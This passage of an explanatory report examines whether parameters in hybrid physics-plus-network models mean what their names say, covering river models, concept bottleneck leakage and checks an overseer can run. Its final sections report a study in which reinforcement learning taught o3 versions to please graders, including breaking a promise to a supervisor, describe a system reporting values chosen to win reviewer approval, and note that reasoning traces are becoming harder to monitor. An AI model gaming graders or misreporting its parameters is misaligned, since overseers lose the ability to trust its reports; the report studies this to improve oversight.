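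The earlier example, in which unemployment was 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation), shows how training on many economies could help. Suppose a network learns from economies where average inflation ranges from 0% to 4% and people expect the average. It can learn that the intercept rises by half a point for each point of average inflation. In a new economy with average inflation of 3%, it would correctly predict 6.5 − 0.5 × inflation. But this rule would fail just after a change of policy if people's expectations no longer matched the past average.

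In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, the blogger whymacro objected that the experiment gave the transformer each economy's parameters and shocks, which no economist can observe. In a New Keynesian model these determine everything else, so the transformer only had to approximate a known calculation. whymacro also objected that the test economies came from the same range of parameters as the training economies. According to whymacro, Apoorva Lal repeated the experiment with parameters further outside that range, and both the forecasts and the predicted effects of shocks got worse.

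Gupta and Imas then trained a version that saw only the outcomes. Its errors were much lower than those of a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data. In whymacro's view, this was still not a demanding comparison, because the filter had to learn how the economy worked from only one series of data.

A real economy has been through only a few policy regimes, so a network that needs examples of many must get most of them from a simulator, which is built on an economic theory. The blog post takes its title from a paper that explicitly uses this approach, Chib and Tan's *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025). About 90% of the training data came from a well-known DSGE model and the rest from US history. The transformer predicted which tenth of its historical distribution each of seven variables would fall into next. It was at least as accurate as a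 standard regression on the previous four quarters for every variable, and it assigned a higher probability to the actual outcomes for most of them.

The blogger whymacro points out that the transformer correctly predicted that interest rates near zero would persist, but predicted extreme deflation with high confidence just before the largest rise in inflation since the 1980s. whymacro also notes that neither experiment tests what happens when the rules of the economy change. In Chib and Tan's system, the theory affects only the training data, so the transformer's forecasts come without parameters that an overseer could check.

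### What a capable agent must know

A theorem seems to suggest otherwise. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. They define that model as the probability that each action, in each state, leads to each possible next state.

The proof shows how to infer these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot presses a button to call a lift, which comes each time with an unknown probability p. Someone tells the robot either to go left first and then have the lift come at most 30 times in 100 presses, or to go right first and then have it come more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the more likely option, so its first move shows whether it acts as if p is above or below about 0.3. Repeating this with cutoffs other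 than 30 narrows p down.

The error in this estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one, so δ = 0.1 means that it succeeds at least 90% as often. If p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. With goals of 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.007.

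The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If p is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.005, nearly five times the probability. So an agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence and still be badly wrong about how often a rare disaster happens.

However, Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover such a model from the choices of agents that care only about the immediate result of each action. The original theorem also assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although for agents that act at random the proof requires a failure rate below one half.

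The theorem does not conflict with the orbit experiment, because it applies to agents that pursue goals, and Vafa and colleagues' transformer only predicted positions. The theorem also guarantees only a model of what follows what, which this report calls a reduced-form model, and the transformer already had a good one. An agent that managed traffic well would have to predict correctly that 62% of commuters drive at current prices. If it could also set a $3 toll, it would have to predict that 27% drive with the toll. It would not have to represent either number as the result of how much commuters dislike spending time and money.

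The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities never change. Richens and colleagues compare the theorem with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. They conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. For example, an agent might know exactly how often trains are both crowded and late, and how each of its actions changes those odds. That can be enough to plan well, even if the agent cannot tell whether crowding causes delays or the reverse. But if the railway relieves crowding in a way the agent has never seen, such as by adding carriages, the agent has no basis for predicting whether the trains will run on time.

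## Does a reported parameter mean what its name says?

A hybrid model can forecast well and still report parameters that don't measure what they are named for. In the earlier commuter example, a logit with no term for crowding estimated the value of time at $18 an hour instead of the true $12, because the time coefficient also included the effect of crowding. A network that sets new parameters every day for every river basin has far more freedom to compensate for errors in its domain model. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested how much a network compensates by deliberately giving it the wrong domain model.

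### A river model that makes no sense

In their ordinary hybrid, an LSTM set the eight parameters of a water model much like HBV each day. They then replaced the water model with each of two others:

- *One bucket.* All the water enters a single store, which releases 1/k of its contents each day. The LSTM sets k and a factor that scales evaporation.
- *Nonsense.* Water enters the slow groundwater store first, then a faster store, and reaches the soil last. The model has no quick route to the river for heavy rain.

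The table shows median efficiency scores across 669 British basins, for years outside the training data:

| Domain model | Constant parameters, no network | Daily parameters from the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary water model | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| One bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Nonsense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None (LSTM predicts flow directly) | – | 0.87 |

Combined with the LSTM, the nonsense model beat the ordinary water model, which had constant parameters, in 60% of basins. The single bucket did slightly better than the ordinary hybrid, although it leaves out most of what hydrologists know about basins. The results were similar in 60 larger basins with little human influence, so dams and water withdrawals do not explain them.

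One bucket can be enough to match a river's flow. Suppose the store holds 100 mm, no rain falls, and the river carries 4 mm today and 1 mm tomorrow. With a constant k of 25 days, the bucket would release 4 mm and then 3.84 mm. But if the LSTM sets k to 25 today and 96 tomorrow, the bucket releases the right amounts. The permitted range for k was 1 to 500 days, so the LSTM could produce almost any flow it predicted, as long as the water balanced over time. In that case k is the stored water divided by the LSTM's forecast, and is a poor measure of how fast the ground drains.

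The LSTM can affect the predicted flow only through the parameters, so it can make up for anything missing from the water model only by changing them. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues note that a perfect water model would need only constant parameters. In one basin, the parameters they examined mostly rose and fell with the seasons, which is physically plausible. In another, most of them jumped around from day to day. The flow predictions there were still good, and using daily parameters had raised their score from 0.73 to 0.90. The researchers advise against using accuracy alone to choose between domain models in this kind of hybrid.

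### Recovering soil moisture

The same study has some evidence in favour of hybrids. The ordinary hybrid was trained without any soil moisture data, yet its soil moisture estimates had a median correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land, a widely used reconstruction of past weather and soil conditions. They also had a correlation of 0.96 with the estimates from the water model alone. So with a sound water model, the soil store still behaved much as hydrologists intended, even though its parameters changed daily. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, mention similar successes elsewhere, including estimates of evaporation that agreed with satellite data.

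This evidence is weaker than it looks, because soil moisture in the one-bucket hybrid had a correlation of 0.82 with ERA5-Land, and in the nonsense hybrid 0.85. Soil moisture depends heavily on rainfall and evaporation, which all the models received as inputs. The nonsense model did almost as well as the ordinary one, so this test cannot show which of them has the right structure.

Other researchers had estimated soil moisture without the hybrid, by training a simple model on the internal values of an ordinary LSTM. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.90. Unlike the hybrid, that method needs some soil moisture data for training. Soil moisture is also a quantity the water model calculates, not one of its parameters, so even a perfect estimate of it would not show that a parameter such as the groundwater drainage time was right.

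### Measuring compensation

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues looked for a more direct sign of compensation. The network can leave the parameters constant if the domain model is right, but has to keep changing them if it is wrong. The researchers measured this variation by its entropy, which is lower when the values stay within a narrower range. For a parameter whose permitted range is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the entropy is 0 if the values are spread evenly over the whole range, and ln(0.1), or about −2.3, if they are spread evenly over only a tenth of it. The entropy becomes more negative as the parameter gets closer to constant.

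They first tried the idea on artificial data, for which they knew the true rule:

flow = storage^1.2 / 24

When the domain model had this form, the LSTM kept the parameters almost constant and recovered their true values, 1.2 and 24. The next domain model had the wrong form: flow = storage / k, plus an overflow for when the store was full. The predicted flow was still almost perfect, but k rose when the flow was low and fell when it was high.

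The LSTM varies k because storage / k matches the true rule only if k equals 24 / storage^0.2, which is about 15 days when the store holds 10 mm and 9.6 days when it holds 100 mm. An overseer could easily conclude that this basin drains faster when wet because its soil changes, when the LSTM was only correcting the shape of an equation.

Another artificial test was more encouraging. The researchers took the true rule and added an unnecessary parameter, a minimum amount of storage below which no water flows. The LSTM set it to zero and still recovered the other values. So a network that is free to set parameters does not always give them misleading values, and the values can sometimes show that a domain model is more complicated than it needs to be.

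The entropy of the parameters is a poor way to compare domain models of different sizes, because each extra parameter that hardly varies makes the total more negative. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's internal values instead, and compared it with that of an LSTM that predicts flow directly. They reasoned that a helpful domain model would handle part of the task and so lower this entropy, while a misleading one would raise it.

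On real data, the direct LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of 671 British basins, so the domain models usually made the task harder. The ordinary hybrid had the lowest entropy in only 8 basins, and its median entropy across all basins was higher than the nonsense hybrid's.

One basin shows how easily a network can use a nonsensical model. The LSTM adjusted the drainage time of the groundwater store so that its level barely changed and water passed straight through. It also made the soil's capacity follow the amount of water already in the soil, so new water overflowed at once. This "capacity" averaged 84 mm, compared with 399 mm when the model had constant parameters. The LSTM had largely cancelled out two of the three stores, so the model behaved like a single store with a delay.

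Although the water model had already predicted the flow in this basin well with constant parameters, the ordinary hybrid also stopped using its groundwater store here. Nobody could have seen this from the predicted flow. A later summary of the work, *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?* (Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, 2026), calls it "risky at best" to claim that a model is interpretable because of the equations its designers prescribed.

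Entropy has limits as a measure of faithfulness. The nonsense hybrid had the lowest entropy of all the models in the basin just described, so a low value can mean that the LSTM learned a simple way to bypass the equations. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore recommend also plotting the parameters over time. High entropy doesn't always mean the water model is wrong, because biased rainfall records can force an LSTM to compensate even when the water model is right. Entropy comparisons are fairest between models that predict equally well, as they did in the artificial examples but not across the real basins as a whole.

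Letting only one parameter change may not prevent compensation. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let the LSTM vary only β, which controls how much rain runs off, and kept the other seven parameters constant. The hybrid predicted only slightly better than the water model with all parameters constant, and the LSTM's entropy was higher than when all eight could change. The researchers suggest that the LSTM was using β to correct the whole water model. If so, β was probably harder to interpret than when the other parameters could change too.

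### When any value fits

In some hybrids, the network adds its own output to that of the domain model:

y = f(x; θ) + g(x)

Here f is the domain model, θ is its parameter and g is the network. If g can represent any function, it can equal y − f(x; θ) for any value of θ, so f + g matches y whether or not θ is correct. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, points out that this can happen even if the data would have identified θ without the network.

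Suppose a taxi charges $3 plus $2 a mile. The domain model is fare = θ × miles, and a network adds a correction to the result. If θ is 2, the correction has to be $3 for every trip. If θ is 5, it has to be 3 − 3 × miles. Both versions give the correct fare for every trip, so more trip records would not help to choose between them.

A common remedy is to penalize the network for large outputs, so that the domain model accounts for as much of the prediction as possible. This gives a single value of θ, but it may be wrong. If trips are spread evenly between 0 and 10 miles, the network's average squared contribution is smallest when θ = 2.45 and the network adds 3 − 0.45 × miles, which means the penalty has moved part of the fixed charge into the price per mile.

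Takeishi prefers the value of θ that leaves the *simplest* task for the network. In the taxi example, a constant $3 is simpler than 3 − 0.45 × miles. To find such solutions, Takeishi uses the idea that a wrong θ may fit only if the network's weights are very finely tuned, in which case small changes to them would greatly increase the error. Each training step therefore has three parts:

1. Shift the network's weights slightly in the direction that increases the error most.
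2. Calculate there how to change the weights and θ to reduce the error.
3. Apply that change to the original weights and θ.

This favours flat minima, where the error stays low even if the weights change a little. The shift does not change θ, because any change to a well-identified parameter should increase the error.

Takeishi tested several versions of the method on six tasks. The table shows one version's errors on three of those tasks. In the wind tunnel task, which used real measurements, the parameter error is the distance from a value suggested by the people who published the data.

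| Task | Error in | Ordinary training | Penalty on the network | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angles | Parameter | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| Pendulum, angles | Prediction | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Pendulum, images | Parameter | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.050 |
| Pendulum, images | Prediction | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Wind tunnel | Parameter | 0.696 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| Wind tunnel | Prediction | 53.1 | 52.8 | 50.9 |

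In the wind tunnel, ordinary training gave predictions almost as accurate as the flat-minima method's, but its parameter error was more than 35 times as large. With the pendulum's angles, the penalty gave the most accurate parameter but by far the least accurate predictions. So a hybrid's predictive accuracy is a very poor guide to whether its parameter is right.

The penalty also did badly on a simulated oscillator whose domain model left out part of the force. Its parameter error was 0.187, compared with 0.013 for flat minima. The cause is probably the same as in the taxi example, with the parameter absorbing some of the missing force.

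Takeishi acknowledges that the method may not find the correct value without specific assumptions about how the data arose. If the taxi company also passed on a road charge of 50 cents a mile, the simplest explanation of the fares would be a price of $2.50 a mile. No one could separate the company's own price from the road charge using the fares alone.

### The part the equations leave out

A forecast can also fail because the network's own part of the hybrid is not identified, even if the physical parameters are fairly accurate. Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues studied this in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2024), using pendulums subject to friction and an outside force. The domain model described an ideal pendulum, and a network had to infer the rest from recordings of the motion.

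Two existing methods reproduced a pendulum's recorded motion with average squared errors of 0.05 and 0.03, and a new method had an error of 0.03. The researchers then used what each method had inferred to predict the same pendulum's motion from a different starting position. The existing methods' errors rose to 2.4 and 1.7, while the new method's rose to 0.07. All three had estimated the physical parameter reasonably well, but the existing methods had not correctly separated the effects that the equation left out.

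The new method trains on groups of recordings, using a few from one pendulum to help interpret another from the same pendulum. In theory, it needs data from at least seven different systems in this example, because the network's part has three unknown quantities. In the experiment, the method began to recover those quantities well at about that number. Someone also has to know which recordings belong together, although on real data Ye and colleagues simply grouped recordings made close together in time.

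### Using causal assumptions

Another way to identify a parameter is to state what causes what. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Hybrid Modeling with Double Machine Learning*, apply this to the carbon dioxide that plants and soil release as they respire. A standard domain model is

respiration = base rate × Q10^((temperature − reference temperature) / 10)

where Q10 is the factor by which respiration grows when the temperature rises by 10 degrees. A network estimates the base rate from other conditions, such as the season.

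If the network also receives the temperature, the data no longer identify Q10. Suppose the true value is 1.5. The network could halve the base rate for every 10 degrees of warming, and the system would then report a Q10 of 3 and make exactly the same predictions, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

In simulations with a true value of 1.5, hybrids of this kind gave average estimates between 2.1 and 2.3, and the spread hardly narrowed with more data. Cohrs and colleagues warn that such a range can look like a valid estimate even though it comes from the starting value and the way the network learns. When they removed temperature from the network's inputs, the estimates approached 1.5 as they added data.

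Even then, dropout, a common technique that randomly disables connections in a network during training, made the estimates much worse on small datasets. Cohrs and colleagues avoided this with double machine learning, a method from econometrics:

1. Predict the logarithm of respiration from the season and any other relevant conditions.
2. Predict the temperature from the same conditions.
3. Calculate how far the actual values differ from both predictions.
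4. Estimate Q10 from the relation between these differences.

For example, if a night is 5 degrees warmer than usual for the season and respiration is 22% higher, Q10 is about 1.22², or 1.5. In the simulations, this method needed less data than the ordinary hybrid, and dropout barely affected it.

On real data from a site in Austria, the average estimate of Q10 was 2.82 when the network received the temperature, 1.32 when it did not, and 1.41 with double machine learning. Earlier research had found about 1.4. The difference matters to anyone who takes Q10 from the hybrid model and uses it on its own. With a fixed base rate, 4 degrees of warming raises respiration by 15% if Q10 is 1.41 and by 51% if it is 2.82.

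Double machine learning works only if the causal assumptions are right. The analyst must have data on every important factor that affects both temperature and respiration, and must also decide what "temperature sensitivity" includes. Warm air dries out soil and plants, which also affects respiration. Cohrs and colleagues controlled for the dryness of the air, so their Q10 describes only the direct effect of temperature. An overseer who wanted the total effect of a warmer climate would need a different number, which might have the same name.

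### Concept bottleneck models

Computer vision researchers have tested faithfulness in networks whose intermediate values are concepts people recognize. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that make predictions in two steps. The first step takes a picture and predicts concepts such as a bird's wing colour or the presence of bone spurs in a knee X-ray. The second uses only those concepts to predict the bird's species or the severity of arthritis. Unlike the equations of a domain model, the second step is usually learned from data.

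A person can correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. In the X-ray test, replacing two of the ten concepts with their true values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether the concepts helped when conditions changed. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared in its own type of place, such as a forest path, in the training pictures, but they shuffled the places in the test pictures. An ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species with different backgrounds share a concept such as black wings, so the background was less useful for predicting concepts than for predicting species. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and the type of change.

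In a model they had trained mainly to predict arthritis, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values made the arthritis predictions slightly worse. The second step seems to have relied on information in the predicted concepts that their names didn't describe.

### Leakage

Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a network gives every crow a 91% probability of having black wings and every raven 93%. Both numbers correctly indicate black wings, but the second step can use the difference to tell the species apart. An overseer would think the model had identified a raven by its black wings, even though crows have black wings too.

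*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly reduce accuracy, and that even accurate concepts can leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes scores for it. One compares how much the predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept does. In the version that *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, the score for a concept is

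leakage = (information in the predicted concept − information in the true concept) / information needed to know the answer

with a minimum of zero. If half of the birds are crows and half are ravens, knowing the species takes one bit of information. The true concept provides none, because all the birds have black wings. The predicted probability provides the whole bit, so the leakage is 1. A second score from the 2025 paper measures the extra information that concepts carry about each other.

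Researchers have tried several remedies, including training the two steps separately. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) suggested that this may work better than training them together. The second step then learns from the true concepts, so it cannot learn to use extra information in the predicted ones. Separate training can reduce accuracy. In Koh and colleagues' original bird test, the error was 24% with separate training, 20% with joint training and 17.5% with an ordinary network.

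Another option is to round each concept to yes or no, which would remove the difference between 91% and 93%. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that leakage is weaker with yes-or-no concepts but still happens. For example, a network could wrongly answer "no" for some concepts in a way that reveals the species. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc solution. It also criticizes concept embeddings, which represent each concept by a list of numbers to improve accuracy, because the extra numbers tend to increase leakage.

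A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, training each once. The average leakage about the answer was 0.05 for a standard bottleneck, 0.10 for concept embeddings and 0.11 for a design that represents uncertainty about the concepts. The fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the picture, not from its concepts. Its concepts carried almost no extra information because the prediction did not depend on them, so the low score did not make them a better explanation of the prediction.

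Other designs add a bypass that carries extra information from the picture to the answer alongside the concepts. Koh and colleagues suggested this for cases where the list of concepts is incomplete, but warned that a person could then no longer change one concept in isolation. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts the bypass as a direct route for leakage, but notes that closing it can substantially reduce accuracy. The choice in hydrology is similar, since a domain model that leaves something out will either predict less well or get the missing information through its parameters.

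Some recent designs do better. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents one that models how concepts depend on each other, and reports no sign of leakage in two tests. In the first, the researchers shuffled the concept labels between training pictures, so that the labels contained no information about the picture or the answer, and retrained the model. If such a model still predicts well, its concept layer must be carrying information other than the concepts. In the second, they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones and checked whether accuracy fell, which would also indicate leakage. A rival design that learns without human labels leaked strongly. These are good results, but the researchers were testing their own design, and the two tests detect only some kinds of leakage.

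### Concepts that follow from the answer

A network can also report a concept without detecting it in the picture. In the bird data that Koh and colleagues used, every bird of a species had the same concept labels. A network could therefore recognize a blue jay from its overall appearance and then list the usual features of blue jays. It would score very well on concept accuracy as long as all the birds looked typical.

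Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, tested for this with 38,400 artificial pictures in which a bird of a known species had one unusual feature. They used automatic checks and human reviewers to remove pictures in which the change had not worked. In one example, a bottleneck model given a picture of a blue jay with a yellow crown reported a blue crown, along with all the other features it had learned for blue jays. None of the bottleneck models or vision-language models they tested could reliably detect the changed features.

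Bader and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have contained too few combinations of features for the models to learn them separately. But the result still means that high concept accuracy on ordinary pictures is weak evidence of faithfulness. An overseer would read the output as "this bird has a blue crown, so it is probably a blue jay", when the model had inferred the blue crown from the species.

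## What can an overseer check, and what do the checks miss?

With a domain model that has named parameters, an overseer can run stricter checks than comparing reported concepts with labels. These checks need different kinds of evidence, and wrong parameters can pass any single check.

### Checking the value

The easiest check is whether a parameter has the right sign and a believable size, which takes only theory or common sense. It would have caught the regression in which a higher price raised beer sales, and the graph networks that implied negative values of time. But only a large error changes a sign. If the beer regression had put the effect of a $1 price rise at −0.2 instead of the true −1, the sign would not have revealed the error. The check is also useless when the developer has built the permitted range into the system, as with the drainage times in the river models.

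A stronger check is to compare the parameter with a measurement made by another method. In the respiration study by Cohrs and colleagues, earlier research had put Q10 at about 1.4, so an estimate of 2.82 was clearly suspect. But the published figure may describe other people or places, and a wrong model may also match it. The nonsense river model's soil moisture agreed with the reference data almost as well as the ordinary model's. An overseer should therefore ask whether a bad model would also have agreed before giving a system credit for agreement.

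### Checking against more data

An overseer can ask the developer to fit the domain model separately to different places, periods or price levels, then check whether the parameters stay the same. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend splitting the data along boundaries that matter to the theory, such as energy levels in particle physics, and not only at random. In the y = x² example, two random halves of the data would both give a slope of about 1, so a random split would miss the difference in slope between the lower and upper halves.

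This check fails in a well-known case from cosmology. Cosmologists can infer how fast the universe is expanding by applying their standard model to radiation from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, or they can measure it more directly from supernovae. The two methods give different answers, and Cruz-Martinez and colleagues note that physicists are still debating whether the model or one of the measurements is at fault.

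A related check is whether one set of parameters fits more facts than it has parameters, which economists call a test of overidentification. Suppose the train is crowded and the overseer has three records of how many commuters drive:

- 78% at current fares and times
- 68% in a month when the train cost $1 instead of $2
- 56% in a month when the train took 25 minutes instead of 35

A logit with two coefficients, −0.15 per minute and −0.5 per dollar, fits the first two records exactly. It predicts 44% for the third, so something is wrong. With a constant added for crowding, the model fits all three records and gives the correct time coefficient of −0.1, but no record is left to test it.

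Both checks miss a fault that affects all the data equally. For example, if employers refund half of all travel costs throughout the period the data covers, coefficients based on posted prices will keep fitting as fares and timetables change, until the refunds stop. The overseer should also choose the facts, since Andrews and Sanders showed how much freedom a developer gains by choosing them.

Physicists also run closure tests, in which they simulate data from known parameters and check whether their method recovers them. A closure test would reveal the problem if a developer's simulated commuters all faced the same two options, because the method could not recover the coefficients. It cannot reveal a fault in the domain model if the same model generates the data. A developer who instead simulates crowded trains and fits a logit without crowding will get a time coefficient of −0.15, which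 shows how large the error from omitting crowding could be.

### Checking how the system uses the parameter

Someone with access to the running system can change a parameter by hand and see whether the prediction changes as the domain model implies. Setting the cost coefficient to zero should raise the predicted share of people who drive from 62% to 82%. If the share stays at 62%, the prediction does not depend on that coefficient.

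This check detects when a system bypasses the domain model, but it does not show that the parameter's value is right. In the taxi example, a system could use a wrong price of $5 a mile and have its network compensate for the error. It would pass the check because raising that price by a dollar would still add a dollar a mile to the predicted fare.

An overseer can also retrain the system with a deliberately wrong domain model, though this takes more computation. If accuracy hardly drops, as with the nonsense river model, then accuracy is no evidence for the original equations. For example, a developer could remove cost from the commuter logit. With a time coefficient of −0.033, the logit would still give 62% at current prices. If the train fare fell to $1 and the share dropped to 50%, a network that could change the coefficient each month would match the new share too, by setting the coefficient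 to zero.

A large drop in accuracy shows that the original equations contribute something, but some of their parameters may still be incorrect, because the original may only be less wrong than the replacement.

### Finding the inputs that matter

An overseer with little time needs to know which inputs to check first. Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*, propose that researchers report how far each estimate would move if each fact behind it were slightly off. For small errors,

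change in estimates ≈ Λ × errors in the facts, where Λ = −(G′WG)⁻¹G′W

G describes how the gaps between the facts and the model change with each parameter, and W is the weight the analyst gives each fact.

Suppose the train is not crowded, and a developer estimates the cost coefficient from two surveys. The first found that 62% drive at current fares, and the second found that 50% drove when the train cost $1. In a logit, the size of the coefficient is the change in ln(share driving / share not driving) for each dollar, so here the coefficient is −0.5. If the correct figure for the second survey is 52%, the coefficient is −0.42, and the forecast share driving under the $3 toll rises from 27% to 32%. An overseer who knows this can check how the second survey chose its respondents.

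The calculation shows how much an error would matter, but not whether there is one, and it covers only the inputs someone thought to include. *Sensitivity to Calibrated Parameters* (2020) extends it to values that analysts take from other sources and hold fixed. This doesn't require estimating the model again. In one existing study, the results were especially sensitive to the assumed interest rate, which the original robustness checks had not covered.

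### Five checks on four systems

The table applies some of these checks to four systems that forecast how many commuters drive:

- *Unidentified* reports −0.05 per minute and −0.125 per dollar, because everyone in its data faced the same two options.
- *Crowding* reports −0.15 and −0.5, because its logit has no term for crowded trains.
- *Bypass* reports −0.1 and −0.5, but a second network overrides the logit and always answers 62%.
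- *Correct* reports −0.1 and −0.5, and uses them.

The true coefficients are −0.1 and −0.5 in every case. The last two rows compare each system's answer with records from months when the train was cheaper or faster.

| Check | Unidentified | Crowding | Bypass | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coefficients are negative | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Value of time is between $15 and $26 an hour | Pass ($24) | Pass ($18) | Fail ($12) | Fail ($12) |
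| Forecast responds when someone sets the cost coefficient to zero | Pass (62% to 68%) | Pass (78% to 90%) | Fail (stays at 62%) | Pass (62% to 82%) |
| Train fare of $1 | Fail (59%, actual 50%) | Pass (68%, actual 68%) | Fail (62%, actual 50%) | Pass (50%, actual 50%) |
| Train time of 25 minutes | Fail (50%, actual 38%) | Fail (44%, actual 56%) | Fail (62%, actual 38%) | Pass (38%, actual 38%) |

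Both systems with a wrong value of time passed the comparison with the federal range, and both with the right one failed it, because these commuters value their time less than the average traveller does. Checking against the fare record did not reveal the crowding problem, because that system's cost coefficient is correct. Only the check against the timetable record caught all three faulty systems. Even the correct system will be wrong once the railway installs Wi-Fi, and the overseer could not have learned that from any of these records.

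### When a parameter jumps

Suppose a system updates its coefficients every month. One month the recorded share who drive rises from 62% to 78%, and the time coefficient goes from −0.1 to −0.15. At least three explanations are possible:

- *The commuters have changed.* They now dislike each minute of travel half as much again, and the new coefficient is correct.
- *The domain model is wrong.* The trains have become crowded, and the logit has no other way to represent this.
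- *The network is compensating for bad records.* A passenger counter has started to miss people, and 62% still drive.

These explanations overlap, since a network also compensates when the equations leave out crowding. But the difference matters for decisions. If the railway cuts the trip to 25 minutes, 44% will drive under the first explanation, 56% under the second and 38% under the third, but the system will forecast 44% in every case.

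The overseer needs evidence that can distinguish between the explanations. Ticket sales could show whether the passenger counter is faulty. A survey that asks commuters to trade minutes for dollars on an uncrowded trip would give about $18 an hour if their tastes had changed, and $12 if not. If crowding is the cause, adding a term for it should bring the time coefficient back to −0.1.

A network can also change a parameter when nothing in the real system has changed, as it did with the drainage time in the artificial river data. Plotting the parameter against the inputs and predictions can reveal this. Fitting the domain model with constant parameters and no network can reveal it too, since the jumps disappear and the remaining errors show where the equations have the wrong form. If retraining from a different random start gives equally good forecasts but different jumps, the data were probably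 never sufficient to determine the parameter.

Physicists have made this kind of mistake by missing an influence. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues mention the BICEP2 experiment, whose team announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe in 2014. Scientists later attributed the signal to dust in our galaxy.

When parameters can move, the updated system fits the recorded 78% under all three explanations, so its forecast errors give no warning. A system with fixed coefficients would keep forecasting 62%. That error would alert the overseer at once, but the forecasts would stay poor until someone found the cause. Running a copy with fixed coefficients beside the updated system would provide both the warning and the better fit.

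More checks also mean more false alarms. If a sound system has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent checks, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. An overseer who investigates every alarm will spend a lot of time on sound systems. But one who dismisses isolated failures might have dismissed the timetable record in the table, the only check that caught the crowding problem.

### Parameters that please reviewers

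Checks become less informative when a system is rewarded for passing them. Suppose values of time of $12 and $24 an hour fit the data equally well, and $12 is correct. If reviewers approve only values between $15 and $26, a system rewarded for both accuracy and approval will report $24. Its accuracy on the training data doesn't suffer, but its forecast for the $3 toll will be badly wrong.

This can happen without the system intending it. A developer who trains several versions and keeps the one with the most plausible parameters will get the same result. But a capable system might also work out what reviewers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, can teach language models to please whatever grades them.

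They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while another party, such as the developer's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure was

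grader gap = rate of compact loops when the grader wants them − rate when the other party wants them

If the first copy used compact loops 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap tended to grow during training. It stayed near zero when the documents set two other parties against each other.

In one test of honesty, o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a task. Whether it kept the promise depended on what it believed graders rewarded, far more in a late version of the model than in an early one. Højmark and colleagues point out that a good score on such a test then no longer distinguishes a model with the right aims from one that aims only for the score.

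These experiments show that an overseer can't assume a system will ignore reviewers' preferences. They concerned coding style and honesty, though, so they don't show that a system would misreport a price sensitivity. A developer could adapt the method by teaching one copy of the system that reviewers favour high values of time and another that they favour low ones. If the data determine the value of time, both copies should report the same number.

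Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend blind analysis, which physicists use to guard against a similar temptation. The physicists hide the value of the parameter they are measuring, for example by adding an unknown amount to it, until they have finished changing the model. An overseer could likewise withhold some fare records from the developer and the system until the coefficients are final. Hiding the federal value of time would be less effective, because a language model may well have seen it in training.

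### Reading a model's reasoning instead

Overseers of language models can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This needs no domain model, and it may reveal a plan or motive that no parameter would show. But it may be getting less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects written reasoning to become less informative as models grow more intelligent, partly because they get better at solving problems without it.

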